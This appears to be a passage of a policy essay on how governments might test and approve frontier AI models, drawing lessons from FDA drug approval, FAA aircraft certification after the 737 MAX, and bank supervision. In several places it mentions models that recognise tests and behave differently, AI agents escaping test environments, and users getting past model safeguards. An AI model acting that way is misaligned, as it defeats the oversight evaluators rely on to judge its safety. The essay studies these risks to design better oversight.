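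AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute resumed most testing around the end of September, after tightening control of internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. During the pause, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which the company said had the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released. If AISI had been the only authority able to approve models, it would have had to hold Mythos 5.1 back, approve it without its most demanding tests, or restart those tests before making those changes.

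The new controls may make tests slightly less informative. A real attacker has the whole internet, so a model confined to a sealed network may do worse than it would in practice. Testers can reduce the gap by copying useful websites and tools into the sealed network, but this takes more work and they may leave out something the model needs. The controls still seem worthwhile, because a public body that accidentally hacks strangers will find it hard to tell companies to be careful.

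### Staff, time and computing power

AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and it has far more money than CAISI. Neither is large compared with the companies it tests.

Zero Energy's main expense was the five months of specialists' work that went into the network, not computing power. At the median prices, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of GPT-6 Astra cost less than $7,000 in total. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Now that two models succeed every time, success rates on the range can't show whether the next model is better, although speed and cost still can. AISI will need a harder range, and models may solve that one on the first attempt too.

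Computing costs could grow, since AISI has found that agents often do better with larger budgets. Testing an agent that works for weeks would cost much more than running a 15-hour test. It would also take weeks, which matters more when a developer has to wait for the result before launching.

Suppose five developers each release a major version every eight weeks, and one team needs three weeks to test a version for one threat. Keeping up would take nearly two full-time teams. Covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control would take nearly six, with nobody left to build new tests or retest old models. The assumed pace is not extreme, since Anthropic and OpenAI released new leading models within about two weeks of each other in November 2026.

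Governments can share some of the testing. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models on cyber capability. Governments can also skip minor updates, or use quick automated tests to decide which models need a full evaluation. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra looked similar on this kind of quick test, so the threshold for a full evaluation would have to be low.

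### Testing again after release

Repeating a test after release can account for changes in tools and training, and it gives testers more time. A team that had four days before launch could spend four months on the same model afterwards, try methods outsiders have since invented, and study how people use it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the company could then tighten its safeguards or withdraw it.

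Testing a model again after release adds to the workload and requires the developer to keep giving testers a version with reduced safeguards, when it has less reason to cooperate. Later tests can't reverse the release of published weights. They also don't solve evaluation awareness, since a model may recognise a later test as easily as the first.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits how many people can misuse a model while its dangers are still uncertain. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to offer it to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A few days may be enough to notice an obvious fault, but one typical GPT-6 Astra run on Zero Energy took nearly two days. For serious testing, a government would need the first stage to last for weeks.

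Anthropic also varies access by user. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos. A vetted security company can therefore use Mythos to find flaws in its own software without Anthropic offering the same help to everyone.

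This arrangement relies on the filters, because anyone who gets past Fable's safeguards has the capabilities of Mythos. Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical way round them and had set them broadly enough to block some harmless requests. An outside test of the filters would therefore be more useful for Fable than another test of the model's capabilities. Vetting users also does not restrict use by the company's own staff, who have the model before any customer does.

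### Putting evaluators inside the company

Of these remedies, only embedded assessments are aimed mainly at internal use. Charnock and colleagues want them to cover at least how the company monitors its AI agents, what it allows those agents to access, and whether its models are aligned throughout their development. An evaluator could check whether the monitoring covers all the important work, whether it raises an alarm when it should, and whether anyone responds.

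When evaluators work on site, developers can show them sensitive systems in a secure room instead of sending data outside. Evaluators can also ask follow-up questions the same day. If an incident happens, they already know the systems and have permission to examine them. Charnock and colleagues note that nuclear power, banking and food production already use on-site inspection.

Embedded evaluators might also help with evaluation awareness, because they could read records of a model's ordinary work, where there are fewer signs of a test. But these records only cover situations that have already come up, and may give no evidence of how the model would behave with an unusual opportunity to do harm.

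How much the evaluators can achieve will depend on the terms of their access. Charnock and colleagues propose that a company refusing a request for information should have to give its reasons. The company could remove sensitive information from a public report, but it could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. The evaluators would state whether the missing material affected their conclusions, and the company would then have to publish which recommendations it accepted.

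These assessments also take up the developer's staff time, may expose its trade secrets, and could reveal something that ends up in court. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, and making them wait before they join a competitor. These precautions are reasonable, though a supervisor who follows an evaluator everywhere could discourage employees from speaking openly.

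Embedding evaluators in a company doesn't make elicitation much easier. They can still miss an ability that nobody has thought of testing, and the quantity of records could overwhelm them, as happened during the Hugging Face investigation. For now, access also depends on promises by the companies' chief executives, and the evaluators can't stop a release. Charnock and colleagues recommend taking serious concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and to the government if those bodies fail to act. Officials would then need enough expertise of their own to judge whether the evaluators were right, and the legal power to act.

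## What does drug approval show?

Medicines regulators already have the kind of expertise and legal power that officials would need to act on an evaluator's warning about AI. No company may sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so people who want AI to need approval before release often use the FDA as their example. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, used it in October 2026, as Shibu reports in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), Hinton said that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI should face at least this kind of requirement.

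### From animal tests to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new drug on animals, usually on at least two species. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA the animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for each trial. The FDA has 30 days to review these documents, according to its *Step 3* guide to clinical research. It can stop a trial until the company fixes a problem, but it rarely imposes such a "clinical hold". A board at the hospital or research institution also checks that volunteers know the risks and have agreed to take part.

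The company then runs trials in three phases, each usually larger than the last:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20–100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about safety and plan the next trials | About 33% |
| 3 | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | Find out whether the drug works and look for rarer side effects | 25–30% |

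Multiplying these rates together suggests that only 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3.

A company that wants to sell the drug then submits an application with up to 15 sections. The application must include all the relevant data the company has collected, according to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*. FDA doctors, statisticians and other specialists decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. They often redo the company's analysis. An archived FDA handbook page, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, gives the example of a reviewer who examines a group of patients that the company did not analyse separately. FDA inspectors also visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or missing data. Outside experts may advise, but a senior FDA official makes the decision.

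If the FDA decides to approve a drug, it works out the label with the company. The label tells doctors what the drug is for, how much to give and what the dangers are, with the most serious dangers in a boxed warning. The FDA continues monitoring the drug after approval because, as its *Step 5* guide acknowledges, nobody can have complete safety information by then. It collects reports of side effects, searches health records for patterns and can add warnings. It can also ask the company to stop selling the drug, and take legal action if the company refuses.

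The FDA doesn't usually test drugs itself. The company pays for and runs the trials, and the regulator reviews the plan beforehand and the raw data afterwards. This is much stricter than AI developers' current self-assessment. FDA staff and the company agree in advance on the trial's endpoint, the outcome that will count as success, so the company can't switch to a more favourable one later. The company also can't run three trials and submit only the best, as an AI developer could by hiring several evaluators and submitting only the most favourable result.

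An AI regulator could go further than the FDA and repeat the tests itself. Repeating a four-year trial with 3,000 patients would be far too slow and expensive, but many AI tests are cheap to rerun once someone has built them.

### How thalidomide led to proof that drugs work

In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The FDA had at most 180 days to object. Companies didn't have to show that the drug worked. From 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver led hearings at which people complained that companies were charging high prices for drugs that did very little.

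Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that the hearings alone would have changed the law. Thalidomide, a treatment for morning sickness, prompted the change after it caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept the drug off the US market under the 1938 law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use. In 1962, Congress gave the FDA control over human trials, removed the 180-day limit and required proof that a drug was effective.

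The scandal was about safety, but its best-known result was a rule about effectiveness. The two are hard to separate in medicine. A drug that makes patients' hair fall out may be worth taking for cancer but not for a headache, and a drug that does nothing isn't worth any risk.

### What delay costs

Peltzman's study is the classic attempt to measure how much the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active chemical each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. The equation predicted that, without the law, companies would have introduced about 41 a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the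 law.

The study then compares the value of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. It concludes that, on balance, the law hurt consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases would have.

This estimate is uncertain because the equation rests on only 15 annual observations, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation explains that earlier fall by changes in the market, but so few observations can't rule out other explanations.

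A comparison with Britain gives some independent support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a fall of 54% relative to Britain. Peltzman's equation implies a shortfall of 66% for 1966–71. Peltzman argues that the British comparison understates the damage, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so the US law would have discouraged them too.

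McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a reply to Peltzman's article in the same journal. I think the largest omission in Peltzman's article is safety, which he left to a longer study.

Preventing even one disaster like thalidomide could justify the loss of many drugs, so the 5–10% figure doesn't show whether the 1962 law was a mistake.

The law did make drug development slower and more expensive. A 1985 article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, put the cost of developing a drug at $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times the figure in the early 1960s. Development times had risen from a couple of years to most of a decade.

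Officials also have a personal reason to be slow. If they approve a dangerous drug, its victims will be in the newspapers, but patients who die waiting for a good drug may never learn that it existed. An AI regulator would face the same incentive, since few people would notice the discoveries that a delayed model might have led to.

### What approval misses

Approved drugs often turn out to have dangers that the trials didn't reveal. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32%) had at least one safety event by February 2017, and the first typically came about four years after approval. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals.

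Most of the events were warnings, which let patients keep using a drug more safely, and little more than 1% of the drugs were withdrawn, so the study doesn't show that the FDA was wrong about a third of new drugs. It is better evidence that a regulator has to keep monitoring drugs after approving them.

Trials miss some dangers because they are too small and too short. Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017) reports that most of the main trials behind approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 5,000, a trial that gives it to 1,000 people has about an 82% chance of producing no cases. If five million people then take it, about 1,000 will be seriously harmed.

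The FDA sometimes accepts weaker evidence so that it can approve a drug sooner. Under accelerated approval, a company can get a drug for a serious disease approved by showing that it improves a sign that probably predicts a benefit, such as the size of a tumour, but must continue testing afterwards. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 36 of the 52 new cancer drugs that took this route from 2011 to 2020 later had a safety action, and two left the market for safety reasons. The 69% with a safety action isn't comparable with Downing and colleagues' 32%, because it also counts routine additions to the label's warnings.

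The painkiller Vioxx is a well-known case of a danger that emerged after the drug went on sale. A large trial published in 2000, the year after its launch, found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller. Merck, the manufacturer, argued that the older drug might be protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because of the cardiovascular risk, without an FDA order, according to the consultancy Prometrika.

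Vioxx's heart attack risk was hard to detect because heart attacks are common. A doctor whose 65-year-old patient has one will rarely suspect a painkiller, so reports from individual doctors are a poor way to find the risk. Lawsuits later produced evidence that the published trial results had left out three heart attacks among Vioxx patients. The journal told its readers in December 2005, more than a year after the drug left the market.

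### Deadlines

Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and in return the agency has agreed to review deadlines. Congress shortened the standard deadline to 10 months in 1997 and kept a six-month deadline for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The article describes how the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two medical researchers, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, investigated whether the deadlines had made drugs less safe.

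Carpenter and his colleagues reported in 2008 that 14% of drugs approved shortly before an FDA review deadline later had a severe safety problem, meaning a boxed warning or a withdrawal, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in their data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five boxed warnings, but said that the FDA's own records were missing some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives corrected figures for 1993 to 2005 of 15% of the 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 5% of the 226 others.

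The correction reduced the ratio to three, from nearly five. These percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few more errors could change the ratio again. But Downing and colleagues also found that approvals close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events. Their sample overlaps with Carpenter's for some years, so the two findings aren't fully independent.

Drugs approved just before the deadline may have more safety problems because tired reviewers rush to finish. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and be more dangerous, but this wouldn't fully explain the pattern, because Carpenter's team found that drugs that missed the deadline, and so took longer, had fewer problems than those that just met it. Fast review itself doesn't seem to be the cause either, since Downing and colleagues found that drugs the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which were probably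 the easy cases, had less than half the usual rate of safety events.

An AI regulator would face a similar trade-off. It could hold a model back indefinitely if it had no deadline, but a short deadline might lead staff to approve a model because time had run out. AISI had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch. Allowing an extension when testers can name an unanswered question would reduce the rush without giving officials unlimited time.

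### Who pays the reviewers?

In fiscal 2021 a company paid about $2.9 million to submit an application with clinical data, according to FDLI (2020). KFF Health News reported that fees covered about half of the $680 million the FDA was spending on new drug reviews in 2008. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites a later estimate that fees fund 65% of the FDA's work.

The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, worries about capture, in which a regulator starts serving the industry it regulates. Every five years, the FDA negotiates with drug companies over how it will use the fees they pay, and it reports to them on its spending and whether it met its deadlines. It meets industry far more often than it meets the public. Staff may also hope for industry jobs. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing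 his resignation.

The fees are still less corrupting than the payments to pollution auditors in Gujarat, because a drug company can't switch to a more lenient regulator and owes the fee whether or not its drug is approved. The fees are therefore more likely to affect how quickly the FDA works than whether it approves a particular drug.

Similar fees could pay for a lot of AI testing. If five developers each released a major version every eight weeks and paid $2.9 million per version, they would provide about $94 million a year, roughly six times CAISI's budget. But each company would supply about a fifth of the money, so the regulator might hesitate to offend any of them. A fixed levy set by the legislature, rather than negotiated with the companies, would reduce this problem. The AI Now Institute points out that an AI regulator might also need to rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft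 or Google, whose models it would be judging, a conflict the FDA doesn't have.

### Which parts would work for AI?

People have proposed an "FDA for AI" since at least 2017. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable systems and that models should have to pass specific tests before deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) applied lessons from the FDA to foundation models. Opponents such as Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson think licensing would lead to "technological stagnation". The AI Now Institute brought together experts on medicines and AI, many of whom concluded that AI did not need an FDA, "at least not in that exact form".

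The most useful part of drug approval to copy is probably the burden of proof, which falls on the company. When a government acts only after harm, journalists, researchers and officials with small budgets have to find the problem. The difference matters a great deal for AI because a failed attack in a test is weak evidence that the model is safe. An inconclusive test delays the model's release if the company has to prove safety, but not if the government has to prove danger.

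Putting the burden of proof on companies also produces knowledge. The AI Now Institute cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. AI developers might similarly work harder to understand their models if they couldn't sell them otherwise.

Control over market entry gives the FDA much of its power. A company that can earn back a $1 million fine in half an hour will care much more about losing the American market. The AI Now Institute finds that the FDA's power drops sharply once a drug is on sale, which is an argument for acting before release. But border officials, who can stop foreign drugs for the FDA, can't stop someone from downloading a Chinese model's weights. A business that can't get a new American model may use an open one instead, much as a patient who can't get a new medicine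 may try an unproven remedy.

The FDA's timing would be better than a review at public release. The agency reviews a drug before the first volunteer takes it, years before the drug goes on sale. The equivalent for AI would be a review before internal testing and use, early enough to have covered the test behind the Hugging Face attack.

Gradually increasing the number of users would also help, but less than it does for drugs. A few hundred early users will notice if a model often deletes files by mistake, but they probably won't reveal how criminals would misuse it. If one customer in 10,000 wanted to make a weapon, a first group of 1,000 would include no such person about 90% of the time. Vetting the first users makes the early release safer but even less informative about misuse.

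### Where the comparison fails

The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, and trials measure how well it works for that use. A frontier model can both write software and discuss a medical diagnosis, so no single endpoint can measure whether it works. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA-style approval suits specific applications better than foundation models. For foundation models, it suggests looking at financial regulation.

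This objection is weaker if the regulator examines only a few severe dangers. It can test whether a model can break into a well-defended network without testing everything else the model does. But such a test measures only risk, while the FDA weighs risk against benefit. To decide whether to approve a model that could help hackers, a regulator would also need to know how much the model helps people defend their systems.

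A drug also stays the same after approval, and the FDA checks the manufacturing process so that patients get what the trial volunteers took. Companies keep changing AI models after release and soon replace them. If a developer released a major version every eight weeks, it would finish five more versions during a 10-month review of one.

The patient population is the hardest part of a drug trial to reproduce in AI testing. If none of the 1,000 patients in a trial has a particular reaction, a statistician can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because future patients will mostly resemble those in the trial. That reasoning fails for misuse, because a thousand attempts to get round a model's safeguards may fail before one person finds a method that works and posts it online for others to use. A model might also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested,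 which a drug can't do.

Drugs and AI models also put different people at risk. A drug mostly endangers the patients who take it, usually on the advice of a doctor who can refuse to prescribe it. Insurers can refuse to pay for it, and injured patients can often sue even though the FDA approved it. When someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients never chose to use the model, and no doctor could refuse it on their behalf.

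The FDA already reviews medical devices that contain AI, and most of these difficulties are smaller for them. A program that looks for tumours in scans has a stated purpose, a known group of patients and a result that doctors can check. If its developer built it on a frontier model, the FDA could find out whether the program detects cancer, but would learn almost nothing about whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent.

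## What does aircraft certification show?

A drug regulator mostly reviews other people's trials, but an aviation regulator also flies the aircraft before approving it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which does this in the United States, is the other common model for AI regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to cars, planes and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. Amodei wants AI regulation to follow agencies like the FAA, with compulsory testing and a government that can block or reverse a release.

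### How a new aircraft gets approval

An airline can't fly a new kind of plane until the FAA has approved the design (a type certificate), the manufacturing system (a production certificate) and the individual plane (an airworthiness certificate). The airline and its pilots need approvals of their own.

Approving the design typically takes five to eight years, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) by the Special Committee to review the FAA’s Aircraft Certification Process, a panel that the US transport secretary appointed. The main steps are:

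1. The manufacturer briefs the FAA on the design, especially anything new in it, and applies.
2. The FAA sets the certification basis, which is the list of safety rules this design must meet. If no existing rule covers a novel feature, the FAA writes a "special condition" for it.
3. The two sides agree on a plan that states which analysis, inspection or test will show compliance with each rule.
4. The manufacturer carries out the plan, and inspectors check that the parts under test match the design.
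5. The FAA, or somebody acting for it, makes a "finding of compliance" for each requirement.
6. FAA pilots fly the plane to verify the manufacturer's data.
7. A final board confirms that the work is complete, and the FAA issues the certificate.

FAA guidance also says that, on large airliners, a failure that would probably destroy the plane should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. That is about 114,000 years, too long to test directly, so engineers calculate the failure rate instead. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and the plane is in danger only if two such sensors fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of this in any given hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in 10 billion. The calculation is reliable only if the assumptions about independence and about what happens after a failure are correct.

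Once the plane is in service, its manufacturer and operators must report certain defects to the FAA. The FAA can then issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair the plane or change how pilots fly it. In the worst cases it can ground every plane of that type. The FAA issued 1,809 directives from 2013 to 2017, about one a day, so it routinely finds problems in aircraft it has already approved.

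### Why manufacturers' own staff make many of the findings

Since 1958, US law has let the FAA delegate certification work to private individuals, called designees. The Special Committee counted about 7,500 designees and about 1,340 staff in the FAA's certification service. Many designees work for the manufacturer whose aircraft they check. Boeing had 1,399 people in its delegated unit, more than the FAA had in its certification service.

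According to the committee, the FAA delegates work because engineers who work on new technology every day understand it better than officials who left industry years ago, and because the agency couldn't do all the work itself without a large backlog. Delegation lets FAA staff concentrate on new or dangerous features. The FAA decides how much to delegate on each project according to the risk and its confidence in the company, but designees may not approve unproven technology, exemptions or special conditions.

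AI regulation could produce a similar backlog. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's lead adviser on AI, objected in August 2026 that an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue American driving licences. He argued that models would queue for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not accept the same limits. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replied that cars and restaurants remain competitive industries despite safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Even if Kahn is right on both points, models could still queue for approval. The FAA shortens its queue by delegating, and an AI regulator with too few testers would be under pressure to do the same. Delegating would bring back much of the conflict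 of interest that outside testing is meant to remove.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. The MAX, a much later version, had larger engines in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model and wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training.

Boeing added software called MCAS to correct the handling problem. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, which can cause a plane to stall, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight.

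*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the fullest account of what Boeing disclosed. The "representatives" in this table are Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic" | No evidence that the four representatives who knew told the FAA |
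| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new could mean more certification work and pilot training | No evidence that the representative who agreed to the plan told the FAA |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS for low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | The FAA agreed, but the officials responsible did not know about the new version until after the first crash |
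| 2016 | A representative questioned whether pilots could handle repeated activation and faulty sensor data | The representative did not tell the FAA |

The 2012 result was important because federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. But Boeing had no legal duty to share the result, and the House committee acknowledges that some of the representatives' omissions did not break FAA rules.

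The FAA at first delegated 35 of the 737 Max's 93 certification plans (38%) and kept the rest for its own staff. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of the certification work, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Delegation normally increases as a project progresses, but here the FAA gave up direct control of a system that it didn't fully understand and that Boeing made more powerful during certification.

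The FAA certified the plane in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The same fault had occurred on that plane the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew how to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

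On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive that added instructions for pilots to the flight manual but let the plane keep flying. In an internal analysis the following month, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, again after a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

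The grounding lasted 20 months, until 18 November 2020. According to HSToday, the FAA had its own staff make the compliance findings on the redesign. But Senate Commerce Committee investigators reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

### What the investigations concluded

The official reviews disagree about how badly the system failed. The House staff blamed "grossly insufficient oversight" and an FAA captured by the company it regulated. The Special Committee called the certification system effective and supported delegation. Experts told it that treating the MAX as a completely new design would not have produced a safer plane. The disagreement partly reflects the reviews' methods. House staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records. The Special Committee described its approach as collaborative and did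 not try to find fault, so it was less likely to uncover concealment.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded that a regulator can delegate extensively without compromising safety if it stays closely involved. But it found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently judge whether Boeing's proposed checks on it were adequate. The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA’s Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) also found that, although Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

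A dangerous plane therefore passed a demanding approval process that both sides had broadly followed. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it checked that a developer had completed every required test but did not understand the model well enough to notice that another test was needed.

Replacing Boeing's representatives with government officials would have solved only part of the problem. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure". Officials would not have worked for Boeing, but the House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with the company on safety questions, including one about lightning protection on the 787.

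The threat of liability also failed, even though conditions should have suited it. Investigators can usually trace a crash to its cause, and Boeing, then worth more than $200 billion, could afford to compensate the victims. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, and the grounding cost it far more. The most likely reason the threat failed is that Boeing's managers underestimated the danger.

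### Reform since the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, kept delegation but restricted it. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical new feature, it must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind that feature. It must also approve the representatives a manufacturer chooses, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with their work. The inspector general still lists two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open. One would update the rule on modified aircraft to deal with new technology, a gap that was one of the main weaknesses in the MAX's certification.

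The FAA also took back some of Boeing's authority over finished planes. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it partly restored this authority, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After both found similar production quality over eight months, the FAA returned the job to Boeing for all MAX and 787 planes from 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

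Alternating the weeks was a sensible way to compare the company's checks with the government's, and an AI regulator could do something similar by repeating a random share of developers' tests. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so the results may not predict how carefully Boeing will check planes in five years. The trial also covered only manufacturing, while the problem with MCAS was in the design. Government inspectors miss defects too. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX because workers had not refitted four bolts, and the FAA itself was issuing the certificates at the time.

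### Learning from accidents

Aviation also relies on several institutions that work after something has gone wrong. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. It finds causes and recommends improvements, but it can't fine anyone or change the rules. Courts can't use its conclusions as evidence in claims for damages, which makes it easier for companies and crews to cooperate.

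Dangerous mistakes in aviation usually don't end in a crash. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system where pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within 10 days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Reporting systems exist to pass on information like the emergency on a Lion Air flight the day before the crash. If the captain had told the next crew about it, they might have survived.

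Governments could create similar institutions for AI without waiting for better tests. An independent board could have a legal right to the logs after an incident like the Hugging Face attack, and a confidential system could collect reports of near misses from every developer. Protection for developers who report should cover the honest report but not the conduct it describes. Otherwise, a company could escape punishment for recklessness by reporting it.

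Airline travel has become extremely safe under this combination of approval and learning. Deaths on US airlines fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019, according to the Special Committee. The comparison exaggerates the trend, because two crashes in 1996, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, killed 340 people. Certification also doesn't explain all of the improvement, since pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and accident investigation improved over the same period. The 2019 figure excludes the MAX crashes because they happened abroad on foreign airlines, even though the FAA had certified the plane.

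### Does the comparison work for AI?

Aircraft certification depends on well-understood physics. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, then calculate how it will behave in a storm no test pilot has flown through. No comparable theory predicts how an AI model will behave in a situation nobody has tested. Governments can fund research into one, but they can't create it by passing a law. Even in aviation, Boeing's worst errors on the 737 MAX concerned how pilots would respond to unfamiliar software rather than how the plane would fly. Much of AI evaluation deals with behaviour that is similarly hard to predict.

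Certification also mostly tests whether a plane is safe when nobody is trying to crash it. No design fault caused the attacks of 11 September 2001, when terrorists hijacked four airliners, and governments responded mainly with passenger screening and stronger cockpit doors. The aviation model therefore suits accidents, such as AI agents escaping from a test, better than misuse by criminals.

The pace of AI development is an even bigger problem here than in drug approval, since the FAA takes five to eight years to certify a design. The FAA saves time on modified aircraft by reviewing only the changes and the parts they affect. Doing the same for AI would be risky, since further training can alter a model's behaviour in areas the developer didn't mean to change. But AI tests take days or weeks rather than years, and every copy of a model is identical, so nobody needs to inspect each one as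 the FAA inspects each plane.

Frontier AI also lacks agreed failure rates, but governments could develop them for some risks. Suppose a regulator wanted 95% confidence that an AI agent would try to escape its test environment in fewer than one task in a million. The regulator would need to see about three million tasks without an attempt, which is possible for short automated tasks but impractical for test flights. The result would mean little if the model recognised the tests or if they didn't resemble real work. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticised OpenAI's plan for relying on measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that mostly don't exist yet. Amodei's plan needs them as well.

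The United States began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, long before anyone calculated failures per billion hours, and many of its rules came from investigating crashes. This history is a fair reply to people who want to postpone AI regulation until the science is mature. But early crashes killed a few people at a time, so the industry could survive its mistakes and learn from them. Amodei accepts that the comparison may not last, because the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon, and would then need stricter controls than aircraft do.

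## What does bank supervision show?

Bank supervisors check banks continuously, whereas the FAA mostly waits for reports of defects once it has certified an aircraft design. The AI Now Institute thought financial regulation might suit foundation models better than drug approval does. One reason to agree is that bank supervisors examine the whole company, including things it never sells.

### Examiners with standing access

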